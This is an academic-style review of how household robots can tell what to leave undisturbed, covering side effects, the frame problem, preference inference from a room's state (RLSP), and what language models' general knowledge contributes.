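# Language model common sense as a guide to what household robots should leave undisturbed

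## Deciding what a household robot should leave alone

People who give a household robot a task, such as cleaning, carrying or tidying, say what they want done but seldom say what should stay as it is. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) gives an example in which Alice tells her robot to go to a purple door across the room, and a vase stands on the shortest route. The robot's instructions give it credit for reaching the door and don't mention vases, so it goes straight through and breaks the vase.

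Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, assume a robot that foresees every consequence of its plan, including the broken vase, but has no reason to count the breakage against the plan.

Robot vacuum cleaners have made cruder mistakes of this sort for years. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar recount two press reports in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020). A machine in Florida ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house, and one in South Korea caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor. Companies have only just begun to take pre-orders for more capable robots that do laundry and tidy the living room (Ghoshal, *Household robot promises to handle chores for under $1,700*, 2026). Vargas argues in *Home robots can already walk* (2026) that impressive hardware still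 needs reliable autonomy before it can cope with everyday chores.

### Side effects, and why a list of prohibitions stays incomplete

A side effect is a change that a robot makes to its surroundings that its task did not call for, such as breaking a vase, trailing dirt across the carpet, or happening to mop up a puddle of juice on its way to the door. Many writers include harm in the definition. Saisubramanian and colleagues, for example, define *negative* side effects as undesired effects that occur in addition to the intended ones. The neutral sense is more useful here because the hard part is telling harmful changes from harmless and welcome ones. Amodei, Olah and colleagues point out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) that nobody needs to avoid a side effect that everyone likes.

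Harmful side effects also differ in how much they matter. Marks on a wall can be painted over, though the robot may need someone else to do it, while a broken vase stays broken. Saisubramanian and colleagues add that a robot may observe a side effect without recognising that it is bad. For example, a robot may see the scratch it has just made on a wall but not know that anyone minds, and better cameras would not solve this problem.

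A designer who thinks of the vase in advance can subtract points for breaking it, but Amodei and colleagues point out that there are many kinds of "vase". The robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls. If its objective covers only the task, it is indifferent to all of this and may cause a major disruption to work slightly faster. Shah and Krasheninnikov listed dangers for a robot waiter that earns one point per dish, and they call their list incomplete. The robot might track dirt and oil onto the furniture, since cleaning itself off takes time and earns no points. It might knock over the cabinet of wine bottles in its hurry, or keep trying to serve dinner when the electricity goes out. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes the general practice of writing out every such constraint as "labor-intensive and brittle".

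More effort would not fully solve the problem either. Some harms go unforeseen. Others appear only when the machine is used outside the conditions in which its makers tested it. Saisubramanian and colleagues report that the vacuum cleaner's trouble with hair came to light only after it reached Asia. The most awkward obstacle seems to be that people mind different things, so a list that was complete for one home could still be wrong for the flat next door.

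A blanket order to change as little as possible can make a robot act in unwanted ways. Amodei and colleagues note that a robot penalized for any departure from the room's starting state would also resist changes made by people, and even changes that happen by themselves. Measuring impact against what would have happened had the robot done nothing avoids that problem but creates another. Shah and Krasheninnikov give the example of a robot that goes out to buy a coffee when its owner wanted it to make one, because making coffee has an "impact" on the water and the coffee machine.

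### The frame problem

Researchers trace a related difficulty in logic, the frame problem, to *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy and Hayes, 1969), the basic paper on a logical notation for actions and their effects. A description of what an action changes does not specify what it leaves unchanged, so someone apparently has to state all of that as well.

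The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives an example with two rules: painting an object gives it a new colour, and moving an object gives it a new position. If someone paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden, anyone would conclude that there is now a blue object in the garden. But the rules imply only that the object is in the garden, because neither excludes the possibility that moving it changed its colour. Fixing this requires *frame axioms*, which state what an action does not affect, such as that moving an object does not change its colour. With M actions and N properties, a designer needs almost M × N of them. A robot with 50 actions in a home with 2,000 properties worth tracking would need nearly 100,000.

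AI researchers got around this by assuming that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. This default is called the *common sense law of inertia*. It turned out to be hard to state precisely, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that technical problem is more or less solved. The wider problem of how a robot can tell what is relevant to an action is still open. For example, when a robot takes a tea-cup from the cupboard and updates its record of where the cup is, it should also consider whether a spoon resting in the cup has moved, but it can ignore the temperature of the room.

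In *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) describe a robot that has to move a desk lamp whose cord has caught on the handle of a glass pitcher near the table's edge. Moving the lamp could drag the pitcher off the table and break it, even if the arm stays well clear of the pitcher. If the robot cannot see how the cord runs, they want it to look from another viewpoint or ask the user before it moves the lamp.

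The frame problem is about which facts an action changes. To avoid harmful side effects, a robot must also know which of those changes people would object to. Shah and colleagues draw an analogy between the two problems, since a designer states the task and forgets "the much larger space of what not to do". A robot with a perfect solution to the frame problem would predict more reliably that an action will break a vase, but it would still need information about people to know whether they would object.

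### Four sources of information

A household robot can learn what to leave alone from general knowledge, the current arrangement of the home, the residents' past behavior, or their answers to its questions.

General knowledge is what holds across most homes. A sweet wrapper on the floor is almost certainly rubbish, while a phone on the floor almost certainly belongs to somebody, and a robot can know this without having met the household. (The contrast comes from Amodei and colleagues, who want their cleaning robot to throw out the one and put the other aside.)

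The positions of objects when the robot arrives give it information that no general rule could. *LLM-enhanced Scene Graph Learning for Household Rearrangement* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2024) shows a room whose owner apparently uses a trunk as a table. A robot relying on how trunks are generally used might clear the things off it, but in this room it should leave them there. The paper also mentions a cabinet that could serve as a closet or a bookshelf, depending on where it stands and what its owner keeps in it.

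A robot learns about a resident's past behaviour from demonstrations, which are records of the resident doing a task or arranging objects. In *TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023), the user types in a few example placements, such as yellow shirts and white socks in the drawer, and dark purple and black shirts in the closet. A language model summarises these as a rule (light clothes in the drawer, dark clothes in the closet), which the robot can apply to a beige shirt it has never encountered.

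Finally, the robot can ask the person exactly what they want. In an experiment in *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026), a household robot does this after receiving an instruction. A scripted reply either spells out the instruction or confirms it unchanged, and the language model must then consider the instruction and reply together.

These sources can disagree. A messy room suggests that its owner does not care about tidiness, but the owner may have just told the robot to clean up. Shah and Krasheninnikov say that the robot should ideally notice such a conflict and ask the owner how to proceed. The sources also differ in how much effort they require from people, which is why someone might want to substitute one for another. Questions interrupt people, and someone has to provide the demonstrations, but general knowledge requires no effort from the household and is available on the robot's first day.

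### Language models and the text prior

This general knowledge comes from language models, which are programs that have learned to predict text by training on a very large body of human writing. In the process, they have picked up much of what people commonly write about homes and objects. A language model takes in text and outputs text, while a vision-language model (VLM) also takes in images. *Toward Grounded Commonsense Reasoning* (Kwon, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes a language model as a function from A* to A* and a VLM as a function from I × A* to A*, where A* is the set of all strings of text and I is the set of images.

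Neither kind moves anything by itself. A VLM can control a robot through a set of ready-made commands, a setup that Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) call a VLM agent in *Look Before You Jump In*. The agent receives camera images and an instruction, then returns either steps, such as picking something up at a chosen point in the image, or a refusal. Their agents include current models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

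A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction directly into arm movements, without first producing text. Developers usually make one by training a VLM further on recordings of robot tasks, so it may retain some of the VLM's general knowledge. But a VLA of the kind that Chang and colleagues tested cannot express doubt, and can decline a task only by staying still.

The *text prior* is a language model's judgment of what is likely or proper before it has any evidence about the particular home. If a model is asked in general terms whether a robot may push a vase aside, its answer comes from the text prior. Once the model is given a photograph of Alice's hallway, its answer combines the text prior with the current arrangement. The prior is called "text" because of where the knowledge came from, whatever form the input takes. A typed description of the hallway and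 the sentence "yellow shirts go in the drawer" are therefore evidence about the home, just as a photograph is.

The term fits VLMs slightly less well, since they have also learned from pictures. *TIDEE* (2022) treats language and visual observation of the world as two separate sources of common sense about where things go. A VLM's expectations about a home it has not yet seen may therefore come partly from photographs of other homes. Those expectations are still a prior, because they are not based on information about *this* home.

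Chang and colleagues wrote instructions for 91 simulated household scenes in which obeying would do harm. The scenes concern danger rather than tidiness, but they show when a model can judge a request from text alone and when it also needs an image. In 27 scenes, the words alone show the harm ("pick up the knife and place it on the baby"), so the text prior is enough to object. In 34, the request is ordinary, such as turning on the stove, and only the image shows what is wrong, so a model without the image cannot object, however much text it was trained on. In the other 30, the words name a combination whose danger depends on something visible only in the image.

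Suppose a model sees a photograph of a desk and agrees with most people about what to leave there. It might have noticed that the mug was full of pens, or it might have reached the same answer from the words "a mug on a desk" alone. To find out which, an experimenter has to ask the same question twice, once with the photograph and once with only those words.

### Where an object belongs, and whether to move it

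A tidying robot must decide where objects of a given kind usually belong and whether to move a particular object at all. Studies often use the first decision to settle the second. *Housekeep* (Kant, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2022) showed people an object and a type of room and asked them to sort the room's receptacles (shelves, counters and other surfaces) into those where the object would be before tidying, those where it would be afterwards, and those where it was unlikely to be at all. An object counts as misplaced if more than half of the people put its receptacle in the "before" group. These judgements are about salt-shakers and kitchens in general, so they don't account for reasons someone in a particular household might have for leaving the salt-shaker on the table.

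In *TidyBot*, the preferences belong to a particular person, but the robot's task is to put away every object on the floor, so it doesn't decide whether to move something.

Kwon and colleagues ask whether a robot should disturb an object at all. In their opening example, a robot told to clean up a desk should leave the elaborate Lego sports car on it intact. For a cup on a messy surface, their test offers five possible states with an action for each: leave the cup alone if it is clean and empty, put it on a coaster if it holds a drink, wash it if there is dried residue inside, organise the contents if it holds pens, and throw it away if it is cracked. The test has little to do with where cups belong. Li and colleagues treat the two questions separately. Their model first estimates the probability that each object is misplaced, then looks for a new place only for the few most likely to be.

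Knowing where an object belongs doesn't always tell a robot whether to move it. Most people would probably say that Lego belongs on a toy shelf, but the Lego sports car should stay on the desk. A dirty cup can be exactly where cups go and still need to be taken to the sink. The question of where an object belongs doesn't arise for the vase on the way to the purple door.

Some mistakes also do more harm than others. If a robot puts a book on the wrong shelf, the owner can move it back, but a robot that wrongly decides to tidy the sports car may take apart something that took days to build. So a model's success at naming the usual places for household objects is fairly weak evidence that it can identify what a robot should leave alone.

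This section examines how far a language model's prior from text can replace evidence from a particular home when a robot has to decide what to leave undisturbed. If the prior is mostly sufficient, a robot could behave acceptably in a house it has just entered. Otherwise, someone has to put time and effort into observation and questions. The section begins with the theory of what the condition of a room can reveal about the people who live in it, and what general knowledge ought to add. It then covers experiments, starting with simulated homes and human judgements about photographs of real surfaces. These are followed by studies in which a model is shown how a home is already arranged, and then by studies that add a resident's examples, past behaviour or answers. Tests in which the robot acts come last, since a robot can judge correctly that a vase should stay where it is and still knock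 it over.

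## Inferring preferences from the state of a room

People arrange their homes to suit themselves, so a robot can learn something about their wishes from the condition in which it finds their home. This is called *state-based inference*, and it requires no effort from the residents. Shah and colleagues base their method on it. For example, suppose Alice has been walking around a room for some time before her robot arrives, and a vase there is still intact. She might well have broken it by then if she didn't care about it, so the intact vase is evidence that she does.

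People seem to reason this way about each other. In *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger propose that when people see only the physical traces someone has left, they reconstruct what that person did and infer the person's state of mind from that.

In the dissertation *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, Shah concludes from a theoretical analysis that the state of a home is particularly informative about preferences for what should stay as it is. People tend to leave these preferences out of their instructions.

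Only some of what a robot finds in a room reflects the resident's preferences. She may have chosen where to put a vase, but she didn't choose to have a crack in the ceiling. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) stress in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* that a robot has to separate what a resident arranged deliberately from what she couldn't control. To do this, the robot needs some account of what she did before it arrived.

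### Simulating the past

Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), an algorithm by Shah and colleagues, searches for the preferences that best explain how the room came to look as it does.

The algorithm represents Alice's preferences as a *reward function*, which gives every state of the room a score:

r(s) = θ₁f₁(s) + θ₂f₂(s) + …

Here s is a state of the room, meaning where everything is and what condition it is in. Each f is a *feature*, such as the number of broken vases or whether Alice is standing on a carpet, and each θ is the weight Alice gives that feature. If she minds broken vases, their weight is negative. The designer chooses the features, and the algorithm finds the weights.

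It also needs a model of how Alice acts. Shah and colleagues assume that she is approximately rational, meaning that the probability that she takes an action is proportional to exp(Q), where Q is the total reward she can expect from then on if she takes it. An action worth one point more than another is about 2.7 times as likely, and one worth five points more is about 150 times as likely. So she chooses more or less at random between actions with similar expected rewards but seldom takes one that is much worse than the best available.

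With these two pieces the algorithm can calculate how probable the observed room is for any set of weights:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(s₋ₙ) × π(a₋ₙ | s₋ₙ, θ) × P(s₋ₙ₊₁ | s₋ₙ, a₋ₙ) × … × π(a₋₁ | s₋₁, θ) × P(s₀ | s₋₁, a₋₁)

- s₀ is the state in which the robot finds the room, and θ is the full list of weights.
- s₋ₙ is the state n steps earlier, when Alice began to act, and p(s₋ₙ) is the probability that she began there.
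- a₋ₙ is the first action she took, and π(a₋ₙ | s₋ₙ, θ) is the probability that she would take it in that state if her weights were θ.
- P(s₋ₙ₊₁ | s₋ₙ, a₋ₙ) is the probability that this action would turn the first state into the next one.
- The dots stand for the same two factors at every later step, and Σ adds up the results for every possible past, that is, every sequence of states and actions that ends in s₀.

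Any past in which Alice breaks the vase ends in a different room, so it adds nothing to the sum.

A simplified example shows why an intact vase counts as evidence of Alice's preferences. Suppose she has crossed the room five times, each time choosing between two equally short routes, one of which goes straight through the vase. If she doesn't care about the vase, it survives each crossing with probability 1/2 and all five with probability 1/32, or about 3%. If she cares a great deal, it almost certainly survives. The intact vase is therefore about 32 times more probable if she cares than if she doesn't. This figure is the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other.

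RLSP then searches for the weights that maximize p(s₀ | θ). It starts with a guess and improves it in small steps. At each step it considers the pasts that could have led to this room, counts each in proportion to its probability, and adjusts the weights to make Alice's actions in those pasts more likely. Shah and colleagues also tried estimating a range of plausible weights instead of a single best set, but this version was slower and noisier in initial experiments.

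### Testing the method against impact penalties

A robot that pursued only the inferred reward would usually stand still. The algorithm has chosen weights that make the present room look like the result of Alice's efforts, so almost any change looks like a loss. Shah calls this a "status quo bias". To get any work out of the robot, Shah and colleagues add the reward that Alice actually stated, multiplied by a number λ that sets how much her instruction counts:

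θ_final = θ_Alice + λθ_spec

They tested this in *gridworlds*, simulated rooms made of a small number of squares. In each one, the stated reward omits something Alice cares about, or could conflict with it. They compared RLSP with three simpler policies. The first follows only the stated reward. The second also penalises any change to the room's features from how the robot found them. The third uses *relative reachability*, which penalises the robot for making other states of the room harder to reach than if it had done nothing. Smashing a vase, for example, makes every state with an intact vase unreachable. The last two policies use *impact penalties*, which discourage change without any information about what the resident wants.

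In the results below, the robot knows where Alice started.

| Room | Stated reward only | Penalty for any deviation | Penalty for lost reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, easy | Succeeds | Only if the penalty is small | Only if the penalty is small | Succeeds |
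| Batteries, hard | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Far-away vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

In the first room, the one with the purple door, RLSP gives broken vases a negative weight, so the robot walks around the vase. It also gives carpets a small positive weight, because most of the few routes Alice could have taken cross one. This positive weight is coincidental and disappears when the robot doesn't assume it knows where she started.

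The second room adds a toy train that moves along a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The robot with the deviation penalty breaks the train immediately, because the train would otherwise keep moving away from its original position. RLSP puts a negative weight on breaking the train and no weight on the train's position, because the position doesn't help explain the state of the room.

The apple room has no stated reward. Alice started with an empty basket, and the robot finds two apples in it, with three apple trees nearby. RLSP infers that she wants apples in the basket, so the robot goes on picking them. Neither penalty can produce this behaviour, since doing nothing already incurs no penalty. Shah and colleagues are not sure the behaviour is desirable, because a robot might do a job it has inferred instead of the one it has been given.

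The score of five out of six shouldn't be given much weight, because Shah and colleagues designed these rooms to show particular properties of their method, including a weakness, and don't estimate how often each situation comes up in a home. The battery room and the far-away vase are more informative because they show what reasoning about the past adds and when it adds nothing.

### The battery and the far-away vase

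In the battery room, the train stops if it runs for ten time steps without a new battery. Alice started with two batteries, and the robot finds one left and the train still running. Alice wants the robot to go to the purple door and the train to keep running. Her instructions mention both goals in the easy version but only the door in the hard version. In both versions, the robot should use the last battery, an irreversible change that Alice would welcome.

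Both penalties treat using up a battery as damage, so neither robot will do it in the hard version. The reachability penalty also gives the robot no reason to keep the train running, because it compares the robot's actions with doing nothing, and the train would stop if the robot did nothing. RLSP succeeds because it takes account of how the room got this way. One battery is gone and the train is running, so Alice must have put the battery in, most likely because she wanted the train to run. The robot picks up the remaining battery, waits at the purple door and leaves only to deliver the battery to the train.

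The algorithm also infers that Alice dislikes batteries, since wanting to get rid of one would explain its absence almost as well. This does no harm in a room where the robot should use the battery anyway, but in a real kitchen, a robot that made the same inference might remove all the spare batteries from a drawer.

Better impact penalties would probably not solve the hard version. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) point out that a simple penalty for irreversible actions is the same for breaking an egg as for setting the kitchen on fire. Once the robot has broken an egg to make an omelette, the penalty gives it no further reason to be careful. Their alternative rewards the robot for remaining able to do other tasks later, such as putting flowers in the vase. On its own, this reward made their simulated robot take a dish of sushi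 off a conveyor belt before a person could eat it, because an eaten dish is no use for future tasks. They fixed this by ignoring any future task that would have become impossible even if the robot had done nothing. The exact version of the corrected method avoided both the interference and the side effects in their gridworlds. But when actions have predictable results, this method gives the robot the same incentives as relative reachability, so the robot would presumably save the battery and let the train stop.

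The far-away vase reverses the result. Alice starts in the bottom left corner, and the vase is nowhere near her shortest route but is on the robot's. It would be intact whether or not she cared about it, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. RLSP gives broken vases a weight near zero, and the robot walks straight through the vase. The penalties protect the vase because they don't depend on why it is intact.

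Shah and colleagues present this as a limitation of RLSP. Lindner and colleagues, who reran the test, say that an algorithm *should* learn nothing significant about vases in this room. Both descriptions are fair, because RLSP's inference is correct given the evidence but the robot still breaks the vase.

Oddly, the robot does better with less information about where Alice started. When Shah and colleagues made every starting state equally likely, RLSP had to account for the possibility that Alice began at the purple door, where her shortest route to the black door would have gone through the vase. The unbroken vase was then evidence again that she wanted it intact, so the robot avoided it. But this inference depended on routes Alice didn't take, and a robot with an accurate record of her movements would have gone back to breaking the vase.

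Homes contain many objects that a resident rarely comes close to breaking but a robot might, such as the glasses at the back of a high cupboard that the robot has to clean. Inferring preferences from the state of a room protects objects best when the resident has had many chances to disturb them. It is least reliable when the robot goes where the resident doesn't go or does something she has never done, and these are likely to be common reasons for buying a robot.

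### What the robot has to know beforehand

RLSP infers a lot from a single observation because the designer supplies a lot of other information. Shah and colleagues call their assumptions unrealistic but expect later work to relax them.

One assumption is that the robot knows the *dynamics* of the home, meaning how the home changes on its own and in response to actions. Without this knowledge, the robot can't tell which parts of the room's state Alice caused. For example, a robot that didn't know that bananas turn brown on their own might infer that Alice likes them brown.

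The designer also has to write the features. Krakovna and colleagues object that this puts a burden back on the person the method is supposed to relieve. It does seem to bring back part of the original problem, since someone who forgets to mention vases in the instructions may also forget to include a feature for them. Letting the algorithm assign any score to any state would not solve this because, as Lindner and colleagues note, it might then give one point to the exact room it observed and zero to everything else. Those scores would explain the evidence perfectly but would not help the robot decide what to do.

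RLSP assumes a single resident, Alice, but most homes show the results of several people's efforts. Lindner and colleagues think that shared homes will probably require new algorithms. They also give the example of Bob, who is too busy to clean his room, so the mess is weak evidence of how clean he would like it to be. RLSP also can't infer preferences about things that don't depend on anyone's actions. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the air, though they consider this of limited relevance to household robots.

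The algorithm also requires an estimate of how long Alice has been acting. If the estimate is too short, the algorithm learns little, because one or two actions could serve many purposes. If it is too long, inferences about what *not* to do still tend to be right, because a vase that has survived for longer is better evidence that she was careful. But inferences about her tasks get worse. For example, if she appears to have collected only two apples in 100 steps, the algorithm infers that she isn't very keen on apples. Shah and colleagues found that, at worst, such errors made the robot behave much as it would have with the stated reward alone. They warn that this robustness may be specific to gridworlds.

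Setting λ is another difficulty, and Lindner and colleagues say there is no clear way to do it. In their gridworld tests, they increased the weight on the inferred reward until the robot's behaviour changed. This was reasonable because they had deliberately chosen stated rewards that led to bad behaviour. But a household robot's instructions may be good, in which case a cautious setting could stop it from doing what its owner asked.

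### Later work

The original algorithm works through every possible past, which is feasible only if there are few possible states. Deep RLSP, by Lindner and colleagues, instead starts from the observed state and simulates backwards in time, using one neural network to guess the last action and another to guess the state before it. It then simulates forwards from the starting point it guessed, with a person who acts on the current estimate of the reward. If the estimate implies that Alice wants the vase broken, she breaks it in the forward run, but the backward run has to be consistent with an intact vase. The algorithm adjusts the reward weights to reduce the difference. It also learns its features from recordings of the environment, so nobody has to write them by hand.

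The main tests of Deep RLSP used bodies in a physics simulator. Given a single snapshot of a two-legged "cheetah" running forwards, the method learned to run, scoring 4,591 points on average, against 13,236 for the runner it was imitating. A much simpler method, which only rewarded the cheetah for resembling the snapshot, scored 6,466, so simulating the past gained nothing there. It did help with a harder skill, balancing on the front leg, which Deep RLSP learned fairly well from one snapshot, while the simpler method produced no similar behavior.

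These results are limited as evidence about real living rooms. Deep RLSP still needs a simulator of the environment, and when Lindner and colleagues tried to replace the simulator with a learned model, the behaviour didn't carry over. In their main experiments they simulated at most ten steps into the past, because errors in the backward guesses built up and 30 steps gave worse results. They also reran the rooms with the vases, the train, the apples and the battery using hand-written features, and got the same behaviour as the original algorithm. They did without those features only in the running and balancing tasks, not in the tests of what to leave alone.

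Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, describe RLSP as highly sensitive to the assumed length of the past, a harsher assessment than Shah and colleagues' own. Chandra and colleagues' algorithm considers pasts of every length and doesn't assume that the person had finished. That matters in a home, because a half-packed suitcase on the bed doesn't show how anyone wants the bed to look. In one of their tests, somebody is spelling a word with letter blocks when an interruption such as a fire alarm forces them to leave. The algorithm has to work out the word and which blocks the person touched. Its answers correlated strongly with the judgements of 200 people across several kinds of scene, and it needed only 10 samples per goal, where an earlier method had taken over 300,000. But it chooses from a known list of possible goals, so it infers what someone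 was trying to do but not what else they would mind.

More recent work uses the idea or loosens its assumptions, but doesn't test it in homes. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study how to infer preferences from a person who is still learning to get what they want, and prove when this is possible. Their method requires observing the person's behaviour over time, so it doesn't apply directly to a single look at a room. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, assume, like Shah and colleagues, that past human activity has improved the present state. They define a catastrophe by how far an AI system undoes those improvements. Their scale runs from what would have happened without the system down to a world unrelated to what people want, so a robot that knocks over a vase does harm but hardly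 causes a catastrophe.

### The prior over rewards

The formula for p(s₀ | θ) gives the probability of the room's state for each set of weights, but not how plausible those weights are to begin with. RLSP can include this through a *prior* over rewards, which adds only one term to the calculation.

Shah and colleagues used a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on zero as the robot's starting assumption about Alice's preferences. Before it looks at the room, the robot treats Alice as equally likely to enjoy or dislike broken vases, and small weights as more likely than large ones. They also tried centring the curve on the stated reward instead of adding that reward afterwards. The two approaches performed very similarly, with some evidence that adding the reward afterwards was slightly more robust. They also had reservations about centring the curve on the stated reward, because Alice gives the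 robot instructions when she wants something to change, so her instructions will differ predictably from the preferences that shaped the room.

Other information could also serve as a prior. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that a general penalty for side effects might serve as a prior for a reward that a robot learns from human oversight. Shah proposes using the result of state-based inference as a prior that the robot would update as it interacts with the resident.

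The choice of prior matters most when the room provides little evidence about preferences. With the far-away vase, the estimate barely changes from the prior, so a Gaussian prior centred on zero leaves the robot roughly indifferent to breaking it. A prior drawn from a language model would presumably include people's dislike of broken vases, which would give the robot a reason to walk round a vase that Alice had never been near.

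## What a language model's general knowledge adds in theory

People write a great deal about what bothers them, so a language model can learn that they dislike broken vases. They complain about the flatmate who threw out their leftovers, ask how to get candle wax off a table, and tell children not to touch other people's things. A model that learns to predict these sentences also learns what tends to upset people.

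### How preferences get into text

Text expresses some of this knowledge indirectly. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013), a study of how computers can extract general knowledge from text, gives the example "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break." The word "but" shows that the writer expected the glass to break. The study also observes that people write more about what they value. A report on a forest fire mentions the homes destroyed and the people hurt, but rarely the chipmunks killed. This imbalance would mislead anyone trying to count dead animals, but it is useful for a robot that needs to know what people care about.

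Language models also seem to learn manners well from text. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as crying on a bus. They asked language models to estimate how appropriate Americans would find each one on average. GPT-4.5's estimates were closer to the average than any of the 555 participants' own ratings, and three later models beat between 96% and 98.7% of participants. The comparison somewhat favours the models because they were asked to predict the average, while the participants gave their own views, and someone with an unusual view may know that it is unusual.

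GPT-4.5's largest error was about behaviour at home. It rated waving to a friend in one's own room at 3.0 out of 9, while people gave it 7.7. It also rated running in one's own room as much more acceptable than people did. Two scenarios don't establish a pattern, but both take place in the kind of room where a household robot works.

### What people leave out

Gordon and Van Durme use the term *reporting bias* for the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. In about a trillion words of web text, "murdered" appeared almost four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" about 15 times as often as "was on time". People leave out what their readers already know. They also leave out unusual but trivial facts, and they rarely state what everyone learns before learning to talk, such as the fact that solid objects tend to keep their shape.

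A robot may find plenty of text about wine stains but very little about why nobody should close a book left open on the arm of a chair. Many of the things a robot should leave alone are probably like the book. They are obvious to anyone who lives in a home and matter only to the person who put them there.

Language models partly make up for these omissions by generalising. Shwartz and Choi, in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, found that models judged the plausibility of common but unspoken events better than the raw text would suggest. But the models overestimated very rare events, even more than the text did. A robot with this fault might be too cautious because it would expect disasters that people write about far more often than they experience.

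Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, looked for the same bias in the captions that VLMs learn from. Someone who photographs two pets writes "a cat and a dog", not "a cat left of a dog". They estimated that only 0.1% of captions in one very large collection of web images described where things were relative to each other. Statements about what was absent, or what happened before or after, were similarly rare. When asked to choose which property an object in a photograph did *not* have, GPT-4o scored 22%, below the 25% expected from guessing, while o1 scored 65% and people scored 100%. Some of the same models did well on questions about position, where GPT-4o scored 91.5%.

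All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do, but the explanation for the scores is more likely to hold. Larger versions of one older family of models barely improved at judging positions or the order of events, because more captions of the same kind leave out the same things. But when Kamath and colleagues told caption writers to include what was absent, the share of captions that did so rose from 2% to 52%. A household robot often needs facts of these kinds, for example that a paint tin has no lid or that someone is about to eat.

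### Homes that are rarely described

People also write much more about some homes than others. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) tested CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on *Dollar Street*, a collection of photographs of household objects from families with different incomes. When the text only named the objects, CLIP matched those from poorer homes less well than those from richer homes. The gap narrowed when the text described what the objects were for, which helped CLIP find unfamiliar kinds of stoves, couches and water sources. A robot that doesn't recognise a stove can't apply what it knows about stoves, so it might do better if it first worked out what the object is for.

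Language models have a similar problem with everyday norms. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with a survey of over 25,000 people in 90 societies. The models estimated the differences between societies at less than half their real size. They were also poor at identifying which societies found a behaviour more acceptable, with average correlations between 0.23 and 0.33. They did better on kissing and flirting than on ordinary behaviours such as talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest this is because people write more openly about differences over vulgar behaviour, but they call this explanation provisional because the survey covered only 15 behaviours.

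If the researchers are right, this is a problem for household robots, because where people leave their shoes or papers is more like reading a newspaper than like kissing. When the researchers named no society, the models' answers were closer to those the models gave for the United States than to those they gave for almost any other country. But the answers were not especially close to what Americans had said in the survey, so calling the models' default American would be too simple.

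### Training after pretraining

Developers first trained the models in these studies to predict text, a stage called *pretraining*, and then trained them further to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. In practice, the text prior behind a current model's judgement about a vase therefore reflects the developers' choices as well as the text.

Further training seems to change the weight a model gives to different values more than it creates those values. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models before and after further training and found that the pretrained versions already distinguished several kinds of moral concern, and that the training altered these distinctions.

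The changes can go in opposite directions, however. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) gave models situations in which a local custom conflicts with someone's preference, such as a guest who is uncomfortable about taking off their shoes in a host's home. Further training made a Llama model more likely to allow the preference and a Mistral model stricter about the custom. Two robots whose models were trained on much the same text could therefore treat the same household differently. The models could often match the majority's choice but were poor at predicting how much people disagreed. This matters because studies of real surfaces have found that people disagree about what a robot should leave alone.

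Training might also make a model less responsive to evidence from the home. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained models towards one side of a cultural disagreement, for example individual choice over the wishes of the group. The models came to favour that side by default, as intended, but became worse at following the other side when told to. Mostly they could no longer identify which answer expressed it. This training was deliberately one-sided, whereas developers normally combine many aims, so the experiment doesn't show how common the problem is.

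*LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark for social intelligence in household robots, gives more encouraging results. It reversed some household rules to test whether models were following them or relying on custom. In 56 of the 57 cases in which a model had passed under the original rules, it also passed under the reversed ones. But those rules were stated in words, and a robot has a harder task when it has to notice a half-packed box and work out what it means.

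### Why behaviour alone cannot reveal what someone wants

General knowledge fills in where a room provides no evidence, and a robot also needs some of it to interpret the evidence it has. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that nobody can work out a person's goals from behaviour alone, even with a perfect record of it.

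They describe a person with two parts. The reward function R represents what she wants, and the *planner* p turns her wants into actions, including any biases and mistakes. Together they produce her *policy* π, which is what she does in every situation:

p(R) = π

A robot can at best observe π, but for any R, some p produces the same π. Suppose a jigsaw has been on Alice's table for a week. This is consistent with Alice wanting it there, wanting it gone but putting off the job, having no preference and leaving it there out of habit, or even wanting it gone and consistently doing the opposite of what she wants.

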